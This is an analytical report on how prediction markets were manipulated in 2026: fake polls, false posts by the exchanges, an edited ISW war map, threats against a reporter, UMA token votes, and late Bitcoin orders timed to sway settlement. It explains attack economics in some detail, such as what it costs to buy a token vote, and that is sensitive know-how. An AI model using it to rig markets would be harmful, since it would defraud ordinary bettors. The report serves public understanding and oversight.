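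The Los Angeles poll spread furthest. The California Post ran a story on it at 10:53pm Eastern time the day it came out. CalMatters' *A fake poll fooled the LA mayor's campaign* (2026) reports that several local television and radio stations also fell for it. Bass's campaign then gave the poll a larger audience by posting it on X as evidence that she was "gaining momentum". Her spokesman later said campaign leaders had read the accompanying memo and judged the poll legitimate because several news outlets had reported it.

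The main polling aggregators, which average other firms' polls, were more careful. According to the Associated Press's *What to know about fake election poll numbers* (2026), The New York Times and the aggregator FiftyPlusOne asked Median for basic information, such as who ran the firm. Median didn't answer, and neither organisation used the polls.

Noah Goldberg, a Los Angeles Times reporter, kept asking questions, and on 17 August Median admitted it had made up the numbers. It replaced its website with a notice in which it called the project a "short-term social experiment". The Guardian then identified the author as Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old recent graduate.

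Many people suspected a pump-and-dump scheme. Prakash denied that anyone had placed bets on the races. Michigan Public reports that Kalshi examined his account and found no trades on the races, according to two people with direct knowledge of his activity. It also reports that a Polymarket employee said he did not appear to have an account there. The Kalshi search is decent evidence about his own trades on that exchange, but the Polymarket answer is weaker because users of the offshore site can trade without giving their names.

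People had other reasons to publish fake polls long before Kalshi and Polymarket existed, though Dayen argues that gaming a prediction market is the only conceivable one. In 2010, for example, the left-leaning blog Daily Kos accused its own pollster, Research 2000, of fraud. Attention is another possible motive. Dayen looked for a large purchase of Bass contracts followed by a sell-off but could not identify one.

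### What prices did

Kalshi's spokesman, Jack Such, said the markets had "barely reacted at all" to the fake polls. Dayen collected prices for the contract on Bass winning the election, in cents:

| Venue | Before the poll | Shortly after | Highest point before the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | 64.3 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| Polymarket | 61 (the day before) | Not given | 70 (5:30am on 17 August) |

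The Associated Press similarly found that the price on Kalshi rose from about 63 to 65 cents within 15 minutes. On Polymarket, roughly 20 accounts bought thousands of Bass contracts six minutes after the campaign's post. Trading had been thin, with a typical trade under $10 in the preceding week, even though the contract had drawn $51 million on Kalshi by June. The Wisconsin and Nevada polls did not visibly move prices on either exchange.

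It is unclear what the buyers were reacting to. The Associated Press counts the 15 minutes on Kalshi from Median's post, while CalMatters, citing the same figures, counts them from the campaign's. If the campaign's post set off the buying, traders were putting more trust in the mayor's account than in an unknown pollster.

Such's statement is roughly right for Kalshi, where the whole rise was about 3 cents. A rough calculation shows how far a trusted poll might have moved the price. A price of 64% fits a trader who expects Bass to win by 3.6 points, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If that trader treats an August poll as an estimate of the final margin with a standard deviation of 12 points, and weights the two estimates by their precision, a 12-point lead in the poll raises the expected margin to about 7 points and Bass's chance of winning to about 82%. These standard deviations are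 guesses, and a trader who had already seen several good polls would react less. Still, the rise on Kalshi was only about a sixth of what the calculation suggests, so either most traders distrusted the poll or few noticed it.

The statement fits Polymarket less well. The price there rose 9 cents in about four days, half of what the calculation suggests. Some of that rise may have come from real campaign news, but real news should have raised the price on Kalshi by a similar amount. Rothschild and Sethi used the same comparison between exchanges to help identify the distortion on Intrade. It is less exact here because Dayen's starting prices come from slightly different times and the two prices may not have peaked at the same time.

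On both exchanges, the price stayed above its starting level until the Los Angeles Times exposed the poll. Dayen reports that the Kalshi price then fell. If Kalshi's traders had recognised the poll as false on their own, the price should have started falling before the newspaper's report.

Profiting would have been easier on Polymarket. On Kalshi, buying at 64.3 cents and selling at 67.2 would have earned 2.9 cents per contract, and a 1-cent fee on each trade would have taken most of that. On Polymarket, the gain could have been as much as 9 cents. Dayen noticed a $6,000 bet on Bass around the time of the release. If that bettor had paid 61 cents and sold everything at the 70-cent peak, they would have made about $885, but a market with such small trades may not have had enough buyers at that price, and nothing shows that the bettor sold.

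The lack of price movement in Wisconsin is not good evidence that traders realised the poll was fake. Hong was already the overwhelming favourite on both exchanges (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*), so a poll showing Hong far ahead gave traders no reason to buy more. The price was badly wrong before the invented poll appeared and stayed wrong afterwards.

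### Polls that misled people for longer

A genuine poll that looks wrong can also move a price sharply. In late March 2026, Loyola Marymount University released a survey with Raman at 33% and Bass at 17%. Raman's contract rose from about 20% to 50% over the following weeks, which Prediction Hunt's *Raman's LA Mayor Win Odds Fall 30 Points to 20%* attributes to this one survey. The Los Angeles Times called the survey controversial, and the contract later fell back to 20%.

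Other campaign news must have affected the price in those weeks, and Prediction Hunt's account is the only evidence linking the poll to the price change. If that account is right, one disputed poll moved the price about ten times as far as the fake did on Kalshi, and for weeks rather than days. The traders who came to dismiss the poll were also moving away from the eventual winner, since Raman came second in the June primary and beat Bass by almost 10 points in November.

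Another fake pollster, Wedgewood Polls, lasted more than four months. It released its first poll, on Louisiana's Senate primary, in June 2026 and then published a run of general election polls. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that The New York Times, FiftyPlusOne, Decision Desk HQ and other aggregators picked up its numbers. On 15 October the firm shared raw data with FiftyPlusOne, whose staff investigated it. Five days later, Wedgewood admitted that it had invented most of its results. Decision Desk HQ removed 17 Wedgewood polls.

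FiftyPlusOne had turned Median away two months earlier because Median didn't answer its questions. Mary Radcliffe, who runs FiftyPlusOne's research, told the Associated Press at the time that a faker with plausible answers could have been accepted. A careful trader who checked for polls in the big aggregators would have rejected Median's numbers and accepted Wedgewood's.

An invented poll that enters a polling average is also hard to detect from the price. It shifts the average by a point or so, and traders who rely on the average adjust a little, so the price chart shows no jump to investigate.

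Some pollsters alter real surveys. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one firm polling Florida's primary for governor reassigned some respondents to a candidate they hadn't chosen, because the original result didn't match the firm's view of the race. The interviews were real, so a trader who verified that the survey had taken place would still have been misled.

### False news from the exchanges' own accounts

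The exchanges themselves have spread false reports. Axios' *Prediction markets have a fake news problem* lists several posts on X:

- Polymarket attributed an invented quotation to Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, who publicly denied it.
- Polymarket claimed that Iran's government had "lost control" of Tehran while a communications blackout made independent reporting almost impossible.
- Polymarket claimed that deportations from Minnesota were so numerous that the state would lose a seat in Congress. The US Department of Homeland Security repeated the post before Polymarket deleted it.
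- Kalshi suggested that the United States and Denmark were in technical talks on a sale of Greenland. Denmark said the talks concerned Arctic security, and Kalshi deleted the post.

Bezos could immediately correct a quotation attributed to him, but during a blackout hardly anyone outside Tehran could check who controlled the city. A trader in a contract on Iran's government would have had to decide whether to believe the exchange that listed the contract.

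Both exchanges also give "affiliate badges" to influencers on X, and Axios found that some of these accounts posted false or satirical news. Kalshi's spokeswoman, Elisabeth Diana, compared the badges to bumper stickers and said the influencers do not act on the company's behalf. She said Kalshi revokes badges from accounts that promote misinformation and rarely gets its own posts wrong. Polymarket did not respond to Axios.

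An exchange can benefit from such posts without holding a position, because a startling claim brings in traders on both sides and the exchange can collect fees from all of them. Axios documented the posts but gave no prices for the related contracts, so it isn't clear whether traders acted on the posts.

Polymarket also paid for videos of invented bets. A Wall Street Journal investigation of more than 1,100 videos by paid creators, summarised in Techdirt's *prediction markets* coverage, found that about 70% showed bets that nobody had placed, with apparent winnings of $1.9 million. The creators used a copy of the site whose address replaced the "l" in Polymarket with an "i". Some videos used faked or outdated news coverage to show wins of about $1 million on bets that would have lost $166,000. Reason's *Polymarket's Alleged Fake Trades Don't Justify a Crackdown on Prediction Markets* (2026)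 accepts that the videos were deceptive but argues against punishing the whole industry for them.

These videos were advertisements and didn't make any particular contract look more likely to pay. They are connected to manipulation indirectly, because they attract people who think winning is easy. A pump-and-dump scheme depends on such people buying at 45 cents.

### What artificial intelligence adds

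The best-documented case of AI spreading a false political report involves Wedgewood's polls. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, had been asking seven AI and search services common voter questions about 63 competitive races since July. After Wedgewood's confession, the nonprofit searched its 151,872 collected answers and found 869 that quoted a Wedgewood poll, covering 15 races. Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false figures most often, in 298 answers, followed by ChatGPT with 258 and Claude with 147.

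The chatbots had mostly taken the numbers from aggregators' websites and never cited Wedgewood's own site. In the Georgia races, 34 of 122 answers presented a Wedgewood poll as the latest survey, and none of those the nonprofit reviewed questioned the pollster. A trader who asked a chatbot to check one of these polls could have received the same false number back, with a reputable source cited for it.

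AI also makes false reports easier to produce, but the evidence that this has moved odds is weak. Axios presents the Median polls as part of an AI-enabled flood of fabricated content, but it doesn't report that Prakash used AI, and anyone could write a three-page poll without it.

Alethea's *Manufactured Odds* (2026) looks for a link between mass-produced content and prices. Alethea, which sells online disinformation monitoring to companies, argues that content farms can use a list of active contracts to see which rumours people are betting on. It counted about 1,600 posts between November 2025 and April 2026 alleging that Tim Cook was stepping down as Apple's chief executive. The posts peaked in mid-November, when the odds of his departure were also highest. Posts claiming that the food company Beyond Meat had filed for bankruptcy rose in late March 2026, along with the odds.

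Alethea says it isn't claiming a causal link, and both examples have other explanations. Beyond Meat published its quarterly results at the same time, which could have prompted both the posts and the trades. Apple announced Cook's departure in April 2026, so that rumour was broadly right. Rising odds could also have prompted the posts. Both contracts were on companies, and the same pattern around a political contract would be just as hard to interpret.

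### Do traders' losses filter out falsehood?

Kalshi argues that its election markets filter out misinformation because traders who act on bad information lose money. In Los Angeles, Such said, the price moved only slightly, while news outlets and the campaign had promoted the poll as real. Amanda Fischer of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, says the markets are very easy to manipulate and that the exchanges catch offenders only after the fact.

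Kalshi's better evidence is that its traders reacted differently to two polls. Shortly before the June primary, a genuine survey by the University of California, Berkeley, and the Los Angeles Times put Bass at 26%, Raman at 25% and Pratt at 22%. Kalshi reported that contracts tied to Raman surged. In August, its traders barely responded to Median's fake poll. Traders might have recognised which pollster was real, or they might have ignored the pollster and reacted only to surprising results, since the Berkeley survey changed the picture of the race and Median's had the favourite ahead. Distinguishing these explanations would require a fake poll with a surprising result.

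In the worked example, believers lose money, as claimed, but the first $55 of their loss goes to the person who invented the report. Losses filter out false beliefs only if believers learn from them or run out of money, and new bettors keep arriving to replace those who leave. The lesson of a loss is also often unclear. Everyone who bought Bass contracts and held them until November lost the whole stake, whether they relied on Median's poll or had better reasons.

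A filter also needs information independent of the polls it is supposed to check. In the NPR report carried by Michigan Public, Eddie Vale, a Democratic strategist who worked on Crowley's campaign, complained that traders react late to polls and news stories instead of predicting anything. NOTUS's *Political Operatives Warn Campaigns* reports the same complaint. Dayen's example is Angie Nixon, who won Florida's Democratic Senate primary in August although her Kalshi contract had never risen above 11 cents. He attributes the low price partly to a lack of polls. One such win proves little, since contracts at 11 cents should pay out about one time in nine, but together with Wisconsin it suggests that traders have little information in a primary where the polls are missing or wrong.

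Whether Fischer's claim holds depends on the market. Kalshi's price in the Los Angeles race moved only about 3 cents on a false poll that the mayor had endorsed, so that market doesn't look very easy to manipulate. The evidence for her view comes from smaller contracts. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found in August that 87% of the midterm congressional markets held less than $10,000. Its press release, *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms*, adds that only 10 markets in the whole cycle had reached 1,000 participants.

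Goldberg exposed the Los Angeles poll within four days because he covers City Hall for a large newspaper and kept asking. Many House primaries have no such reporter. Traders could check polls themselves, but in a market like the one in the worked example, they would have to tie up $643, possibly until the election, for an expected profit of $76.

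## Attacks on the source that settles the contract

A fake poll makes money only if other traders believe it and buy, but falsifying the settlement doesn't depend on persuading them, because the exchange pays $1 for every contract on the side it records as the winner. In the worked example of a fake poll, the manipulator bought 288 contracts for $65 and sold them for $119. If a false result had settled those contracts in the manipulator's favor, they would have paid $288.

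Traders who correctly think the event won't happen even help the manipulator, because they sell cheap "Yes" contracts that will pay in full. Once the falsehood is in the resolution source, a trader who recognises it still has no reason to bet against it unless they expect someone to overturn the result.

### From the rules to the payout

A contract's title only summarises the question. The rules below it define the event, the deadline and the resolution source, and their exact wording can decide who gets paid. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026) describes a contract on whether Ayatollah Ali Khamenei would be "out" as Iran's supreme leader by 28 February. Traders had bet more than $115 million on it, and days after the deadline Polymarket had paid neither side because traders were still arguing about the timing. Kalshi's users complained about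 a refusal to pay. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026), the exchange declined to pay out on bets that Khamenei would be ousted, citing its policy against bets on a person's death.

Kalshi applies its own rules. Polymarket's offshore site relies on UMA, an "optimistic" oracle, which means that it accepts a reported result unless somebody objects. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives the timings, and Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed the order of events from blockchain records:

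1. A proposer reports the outcome and posts a bond, a deposit that they lose if the report fails.
2. Other people have between two hours and two days, depending on the contract, to dispute the report.
3. If nobody does, the reported outcome becomes final and the contract pays.
4. A first dispute resets the question, and someone makes a new proposal.
5. A further dispute can send the question to a vote among holders of UMA's cryptocurrency token. They vote in secret and then reveal their votes, which takes 48 to 96 hours. Those who voted for the losing answer forfeit some of their tokens.

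Nechepurenko counted 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposals, about 1%, so nearly every contract pays whatever the first proposer reported. This is harmless when the answer is obvious. Otherwise, the dispute process protects traders only if someone notices a false report in time and will match the proposer's bond, which was $750 in one 2025 contract. If the traders who would lose from a false report on a turnout contract have only $300 at stake in total, a dispute may not seem worth the trouble, even though a successful challenger recovers the bond.

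The rules can also change while people hold contracts. Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications that Polymarket's market creators added. Most came after the contract's request to the oracle opened but before anyone proposed an outcome. A clarification can remove an ambiguity, but it can also change what a contract is worth after people have bought it.

### The map of Myrnohrad

In November 2025, Polymarket listed a contract on whether Russia would capture a road junction in Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by 11:59pm Eastern time on 15 November. The resolution source was an interactive map published by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank. According to the rules reproduced by Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, "Yes" would win if any part of the junction was shaded red on the map by the deadline, even if Russia later lost the junction. Another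 group's map, DeepState, could replace ISW's only if ISW's was unavailable, not if the two maps disagreed.

Around the deadline, someone at the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) shaded the junction red on its map to show a Russian advance. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that nothing indicated such an advance, and that Ukraine was still fighting for the town when the article appeared. The contract settled as "Yes" and paid the winners, and by morning the shading was gone. ISW's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), published on 17 November, called the edit "unauthorized and unapproved" and apologised. It dated the edit to the night of 15–16 November and said ISW had removed the shading before that day's work began.

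404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* puts the edit just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, early morning in Washington and about 18 hours before the deadline. That conflicts with ISW's account. A time of 10:48pm in Washington would fit both ISW's account and the deadline, but this explanation for the difference is only a guess.

The trades recorded by Struct show how little the truth about who held the junction mattered by the end. In the last 25 trades, "Yes" cost more than 99 cents. One buyer spent about $10,200 on "Yes" at 99.9 cents for a possible gain of $10. Such a buyer needed to believe only that the contract would settle on the map as it stood, even if Russia didn't hold the junction. Others bought "No" for a tenth of a cent, which would pay only if the ruling went the other way.

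They had some reason to hope, because the rules excluded "temporary glitches or errors in the map". But ISW didn't publicly disown the edit until the 17th, after the contract had paid out. Anyone who challenged the result that night would have had to argue, without ISW's support, that the map was wrong.

Responsible Statecraft reports that users put $1.3 million into the market on Myrnohrad, but that is not the volume of the contract that expired on 15 November, for which Struct lists $289,000 and 576 traders. Contracts on the same junction with deadlines of 31 October and 21 November had volumes of $293,000 and $15,000, so the three total about $597,000. The $1.3 million may include other deadlines or count volume differently.

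The reported return of up to 33,000% is arithmetically possible. A trader who bought "Yes" at about 0.3 cents would gain about $33,000 on a $100 stake. That money would come from people who had paid 99.7 cents for a "No", expecting to earn 0.3 cents. But 33,000% is the highest return anyone stood to earn, and it doesn't show how much anyone staked at that price or how much the winners made in total.

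The edit may have decided more than one contract, because losing the junction afterwards would not change the result of contracts with later deadlines either. The price of "Yes" in the 21 November contract, which had 49 traders, also reached 99.9 cents.

Nobody has established why the edit was made. On 18 November, ISW removed a researcher's name from its list of map creators and from its website, and one unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that he had been fired. ISW did not confirm this, and its statement did not mention betting. The headline of Militarnyi's *In November, an ISW Analyst Manipulated the Situation in Myrnohrad* treats the motive as settled, but the article says nobody knows whether the employee's actions were connected to the bets. Proving a connection would require evidence that he, or someone he knew, held "Yes" contracts.

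The circumstantial case rests on the edit's timing and place. An edit to the very junction named in a contract, close to its deadline, is hard to put down to chance, even though Polymarket had nearly 100 active contracts on the war by mid-November, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian war-tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket*, and a careless edit could have coincided with one of them. Bettors also suspected an earlier ISW edit, which showed Russia holding a railway in Kupiansk on 29 October, shortly before another contract settled. Rival maps disagreed with that edit, but maps of an active front often disagree.

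ISW never agreed to settle bets, and it told 404 Media that it strenuously objected to this use of its maps. DeepState also objected when a tool for Polymarket traders used its data. Organisations like these design their checks for readers, who are little affected if a map gets one junction wrong overnight.

### Threats over a missile report

Bettors who can't edit a source can put pressure on the person who writes it. On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of the Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Beit Shemesh and injured nobody. A Polymarket contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day excluded missiles that Israel had intercepted, so Fabian's post supported "Yes".

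In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (2026), Fabian describes the pressure he then faced to change his report. Strangers emailed to say that the object was debris from an interception and asked for a correction. He replied that the explosion in the footage was too large for a fragment. A journalist at another outlet passed on a similar request from an acquaintance, who turned out to be a bettor and had offered the journalist a share of the winnings if Fabian changed the story. Then a man calling himself Haim sent messages about Fabian's home and family and threatened that, if the bettors lost $900,000, they would spend at least as much to "finish" him. Fabian went to the police and left the report as it was.

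One bettor also forged a screenshot of an email in which Fabian appeared to accept that Israel had intercepted the missile, and someone posted it on X. UMA's voters judge a dispute on the evidence available to them, so a forged admission might have worked nearly as well as a real correction, without the journalist's cooperation.

Most of the money was bet after the missile fell. A Washington Post analysis published in The Philadelphia Inquirer found that bettors had about $200,000 at stake at the end of 10 March and wagered another $7 million during the dispute. One trader stood to win $1.6 million if "Yes" won. The later bettors were betting on how UMA's voters would rule, and Polymarket was still taking their bets six days after the event. Fabian gives a total of more than $14 million, about twice the Post's, possibly because the two counted trades differently.

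Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved and would pass their details to the authorities. Fabian worries that another reporter might take the money. Reporters can also bet themselves. *Why We Changed Our Code of Ethics to Address Prediction Markets* (Sorbara, 2026) gives this as one reason ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, revised its code. ProPublica's journalists may no longer take part in these markets, according to Vincent's *Prediction Markets, News Reporting and Ethical Stakes*.

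Fabian's case concerned a war, but a local election contract could also depend on a single reporter. If a contract paid out based on whether a House candidate withdrew by Friday, and only one local newspaper covered the race, bettors would know whom to pressure. They would probably apply less pressure, since the sums would be smaller.

### The vote on a minerals deal

The best-known disputed UMA ruling was about whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April 2025. The price of "Yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although the two governments had not reached an official agreement. Malwa (2025), in *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*, reports that the contract settled as "Yes" and that many users blamed a "whale", a large holder of UMA tokens.

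ForkLog (2025), citing the journalist Colin Wu, reports that one holder cast 5 million tokens, 25% of the votes, through three accounts. Wu wrote that the holder profited from the false result. That would require the holder, or someone working with them, to have owned "Yes" contracts. Without a record of those holdings, outsiders could not tell a manipulator from a voter who was simply wrong.

A quarter of the votes wasn't enough to decide the ruling alone. If 5 million tokens were a quarter of the total, holders cast about 20 million. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, reports that a 65% share is enough to pass, which would have been 13 million. On that basis, other holders supplied about 8 million of the "Yes" votes.

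They may have had a financial reason to agree with the whale. UMA penalises voters who end up on the losing side, so the safest vote is the one a holder expects others to cast. Usually that is the truth, because everyone can see it and expects others to choose it. But *SoK* points out that holders may fear voting for the truth if a whale visibly backs a false answer early. Secret ballots make it harder to show a vote early, but a whale can still announce how they will vote.

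Polymarket said the contract had settled too soon, but refused refunds because it said this was not a "market failure". People who had correctly bet that there would be no deal by then lost their whole stake. UMA later restricted who may propose outcomes, according to Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*. This may reduce false proposals, but it doesn't affect who votes on disputes that reach a vote.

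### Why a token vote can be bought

An attacker who buys enough UMA tokens to control a vote still owns them afterwards, just as someone who buys contracts to move a price still owns the contracts. The usual defence of UMA is that the tokens would cost more than anyone could gain from a false result, but this counts the full purchase price as a loss.

Suppose an attacker needs 13 million tokens and buys them at $1 each. If the false ruling then lowers the token's price by 20%, the attacker loses $2.6 million of the $13 million spent. The attack is profitable if the winnings exceed that loss. Buying that many tokens would raise their price, so the true cost would be higher. But the same tokens can decide several disputes at once, and the attacker can hold contracts in all of them.

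Existing token holders could attack without buying more tokens. When *SoK* appeared in October 2025, the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and the largest 13 more than 65%. A few of them could agree to settle a contract falsely, or an outsider could pay them to do it. The only costs would be any payments and the fall in the value of their tokens. *SoK* adds that if a successful attack lowers the token's price, the next one is cheaper.

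An attacker can profit only from the contracts other people will sell, which limits attacks in thin markets. A turnout contract with $800 in it, for example, isn't worth a bribe. The most attractive targets are large contracts with ambiguous rules, where a false ruling can pass as a matter of interpretation.

There is some evidence that most votes are honest. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave AI models the rules of 259 disputed Polymarket contracts and let them search only for information available before the ruling. The best model agreed with UMA's final result in 90% of cases, which would be unlikely if token holders often voted for plainly false answers. However, the model may have found the same arguments online that persuaded the voters. A 90% agreement rate would also be consistent with attacks on a few lucrative contracts, which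 are the ones an attacker would choose.

### Outcomes that one person controls

Some contracts depend on something one person can do, so a manipulator may not need to corrupt a source or a vote. In spring 2025, Polymarket asked whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June. The contract drew more than $200 million in volume. Zelenskyy attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disagreed about whether this was a suit. Wen and colleagues recount that people proposed and disputed both answers before a UMA vote settled on "No". Losing traders alleged unfairness, and UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied any manipulation.

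Most of the argument was about the definition of a suit, but the contract was also weak because Zelenskyy could have decided the outcome by putting on a matching suit and tie. Nothing suggests he took any interest in the bets, but an aide could have traded on knowledge of his plans or fixed the result by choosing his clothes.

Contracts on what a politician will say are even easier to fix. Masnick (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report about a paid creator's video, which showed a $100,000 win on whether Trump would publicly say "McDonald's". A speaker or speechwriter could include or omit a word with almost no political consequence. If a friend had bought 5,000 contracts at 10 cents each, saying the word would turn the friend's $500 into $5,000.

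The resolution source would report such an outcome accurately, and no one would have to lie. The friend's purchase would be insider trading if the speaker had planned to use the word anyway, but adding the word because of the bet would be settlement manipulation. Outsiders would see the same trade and the same speech in both cases.

A candidate who has no chance of winning and plans to drop out can decide which of several dated contracts pays out by choosing the day of withdrawal. The candidate gives up very little by waiting two days. In September 2026, the CFTC warned about contracts that are open to this kind of control.

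### Contracts that settle on another contract's price

Polymarket also lists contracts on the prices of its own contracts. *When Derivatives Distort The Odds On Polymarket, Fake News Follows* (Edelstein, 2026) describes one from September 2024 on who would be ahead in the presidential market on a particular Friday. Kamala Harris was trading at around 47 cents and Trump at 51. The economist Rajiv Sethi reported at the time that a group of traders, including one who bet about $2.5 million, bet heavily on Harris to put her ahead for most of the minutes between noon and 3pm.

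Reversion gives little protection against this, because the push only has to last part of an afternoon. It can also lose money, as long as the side bet earns more. A five-point push in a typical political contract has an expected loss of about $1,000, but a trader who holds 10,000 side contracts bought at 30 cents earns $7,000 on them if the push succeeds. The incentive to push therefore depends on the size of the side bet, and traders on the other side of that bet have a reason to push back.

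Such a contest can raise or lower a price without any new information. A side contract in February 2026 asked whether the odds of Jesus Christ returning before 2027 would be above 5% during one hour on 17 February. Edelstein reports that the main contract had traded at around 2.5 cents and climbed to 4.7 after the side contract appeared. Polymarket promoted the rise on X. The buyers never pushed the odds to 5%, and the side contract, which drew $665,000 in trades, paid nothing to those holding "Yes". Edelstein counted at least nine such contracts at the time, including one on whether the Democrats' odds of winning the Senate would overtake the Republicans' by 31 March.

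If someone raises the odds in this way, a news report of them would state the price correctly but be wrong about why it rose. In the Harris case, the traders wanted a payout, and a misleading headline would have been a side effect.

### Manipulating Bitcoin to win a five-minute bet

The strongest statistical evidence of settlement manipulation comes from cryptocurrency contracts. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied Polymarket contracts that opened every five minutes, day and night, and paid $1 if Bitcoin's price was at least as high at the end of the five minutes as at the start. The contracts settled on a price compiled from many exchanges, but the price on the largest, Binance, closely tracked it.

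Their model connects the market for the contract with the market for Bitcoin:

1. Someone buys "Up" for 50 cents. This may be a manipulator or an ordinary bettor, and the dealers who quote prices can't tell which.
2. An order arrives in the Bitcoin market. A purchase puts the price above the level at which "Up" pays, and a sale puts it below.
3. Just before the close, the manipulator can buy Bitcoin. They do nothing if the price is already high enough, and buy if it is too low.
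4. The contract settles on the closing price, plus a small random error that stands for everything the manipulator can't control.

The manipulator buys Bitcoin to push up its price when this raises the expected payout by more than the amount they overpay. In Dai and colleagues' example, the asset ends up worth $1 more or $1 less than the level at which "Up" pays. By their formulas, buying after an early sale costs about 27 cents more than the asset is worth and raises the chance of collecting $1 from zero to about 37%, a gain of about 10 cents. An early sale happens half the time, so the manipulator's average profit is about 5 cents per contract.

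In this example, the manipulator takes part in only about 4% of contracts. If the manipulator did so more often, Bitcoin dealers would expect late purchases to be pushes and would raise the price less in response. Even occasional pushes hurt ordinary bettors. Dealers raise the price somewhat less after every late purchase, so it recovers less after an early sale. An ordinary bettor still pays 50 cents for "Up" but now wins only 47% of the time.

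The contract launched on 12 February 2026, so Dai and colleagues could compare trading before and after. In the last ten seconds of each window, the net flow of orders on Binance rose by about 50% after the launch. The increase was nearly four times as large when the two sides were almost level, which is when moving the price is most likely to change the result. About a quarter of the price movement in those close contests reversed within ten seconds, and about a tenth in the others, whereas real news would have moved the price for longer.

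Dai and colleagues then labelled the tenth of windows with the most unusual late order flow, about 1,600, as manipulated. In these windows, a side that traders had given a 90% to 100% chance lost 34% of the time when the late orders went against it, compared with 1% in normal windows. This comparison is weaker evidence than the reversal, because a large late order placed for any reason will sometimes make the favourite lose. Such orders could be innocent hedging by dealers who had sold the contract, but Dai and colleagues reject that explanation because a nearly decided contract leaves a dealer with little to hedge.

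They classified 821 of about 243,000 wallets as manipulators, based on their profits in those windows. These wallets made $8.2 million there and roughly broke even elsewhere, while retail traders lost $7.6 million. A group chosen for its profits is bound to look successful, and some of its members must have been lucky, so the totals are less certain than the pattern in the Bitcoin orders.

A rule change in August 2026 provided a further test. Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, soon taken over 60 seconds, so a ten-second push counted for only a sixth as much. The burst of late orders largely disappeared. A group of 921 wallets chosen in the same way made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Wallets that had profited by luck would have done worse anyway, but luck doesn't explain why most of the late orders stopped.

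### What carries over to politics

Dai and colleagues point out that elections differ from asset prices because traders don't control the result. Traders can't change a vote count by placing orders in a contract's last ten seconds. Most congressional markets are on the winner or the margin of victory, and these settle on vote counts, which election officials, campaigns and reporters all check. A contract on the margin in a safe House seat may therefore be very hard to settle falsely even if its price is cheap to move.

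The exact political equivalent of the Bitcoin bet is a contract on another contract's price, where the trader can push the settling price directly. A trader could similarly manipulate a contract that settled on a candidate's polling average by inventing a poll instead of buying Bitcoin. Several aggregators accepted Wedgewood's fake polls, so this would not have needed much money.

Thin trading also makes this kind of attack easier. Of the windows that Dai and colleagues labelled as manipulated, 56% were overnight and 44% were at weekends, compared with 40% and 27% of normal windows. A given sum moved Bitcoin's price furthest at these times. A manipulator of a political side contract would have similar reasons to prefer one that settles when few people are trading, and the main contract on a House race might have few traders at any hour.

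Dai and colleagues could find the pattern because the same contract settled 288 times a day, which gave them thousands of ordinary windows for comparison. Their method doesn't work for a contract on one speech or one withdrawal, which settles only once. If a senator uses an unlikely word and a new account wins $4,500, investigators have a single suspicious trade and nothing to compare it with. They would need to know who owned the account, which public trading data don't show.

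## How moved odds become news

A propagandist who moves a candidate's price wants publicity, unlike someone who rigs a settlement for the payout. That requires people outside the market to see the new price. By the 2026 midterms, the public could see these prices in television graphics, news articles, campaign messages and posts by influencers whom the exchanges paid.

### Why a quoted price is worth paying for

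A published poll normally names the pollster and gives the sample size and dates. A quoted price usually comes with only the exchange's name, so readers can't see that one supporter may have supplied most of the money. Free Systems' *When Predictions Become News* quotes a 1999 email in which the Free Democrats in Berlin told members that many citizens took the market's figures for opinion polls. The party stood at 4.23%, just below the 5% it needed for seats, so the email asked members to raise the price in the last days of the campaign.

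For such a buyer, the trading loss is an advertising cost, and the campaign can publicize the odds itself. Breen's *Prediction Market Odds Are Shaping Political Narratives, Raising Manipulation Questions* recounts that Eric Swalwell, then running for governor of California, told a forum that he led "every predictive market" and posted a Kalshi chart on X. Nothing suggests that anyone had manipulated those odds, but a candidate who had pushed up the price could have used the chart in the same way.

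A campaign might also want to lower its own candidate's price. A front-runner who fears her supporters will stay home could buy her opponent's contracts to make the race look close. Observers therefore can't tell from the direction of a price change who paid for it.

### The agreements between exchanges and newsrooms

The main agreements are recent. Ibrahim and Zaki list the first four below, and *Most Americans oppose election betting* (Sataua, 2026) reports the fifth.

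| News organisation | Exchange | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | Kalshi | 2 December 2025 |
| CNBC | Kalshi | 4 December 2025 |
| Dow Jones, publisher of the Wall Street Journal | Polymarket | 7 January 2026 |
| Fox | Kalshi | 17 March 2026 |
| CBS News | Kalshi | 30 September 2026 |

CBS, which has shared an owner with CNN since October, said it would show Kalshi's prices in real time alongside its own polling. The Associated Press instead licenses its vote counts and race calls to Kalshi.

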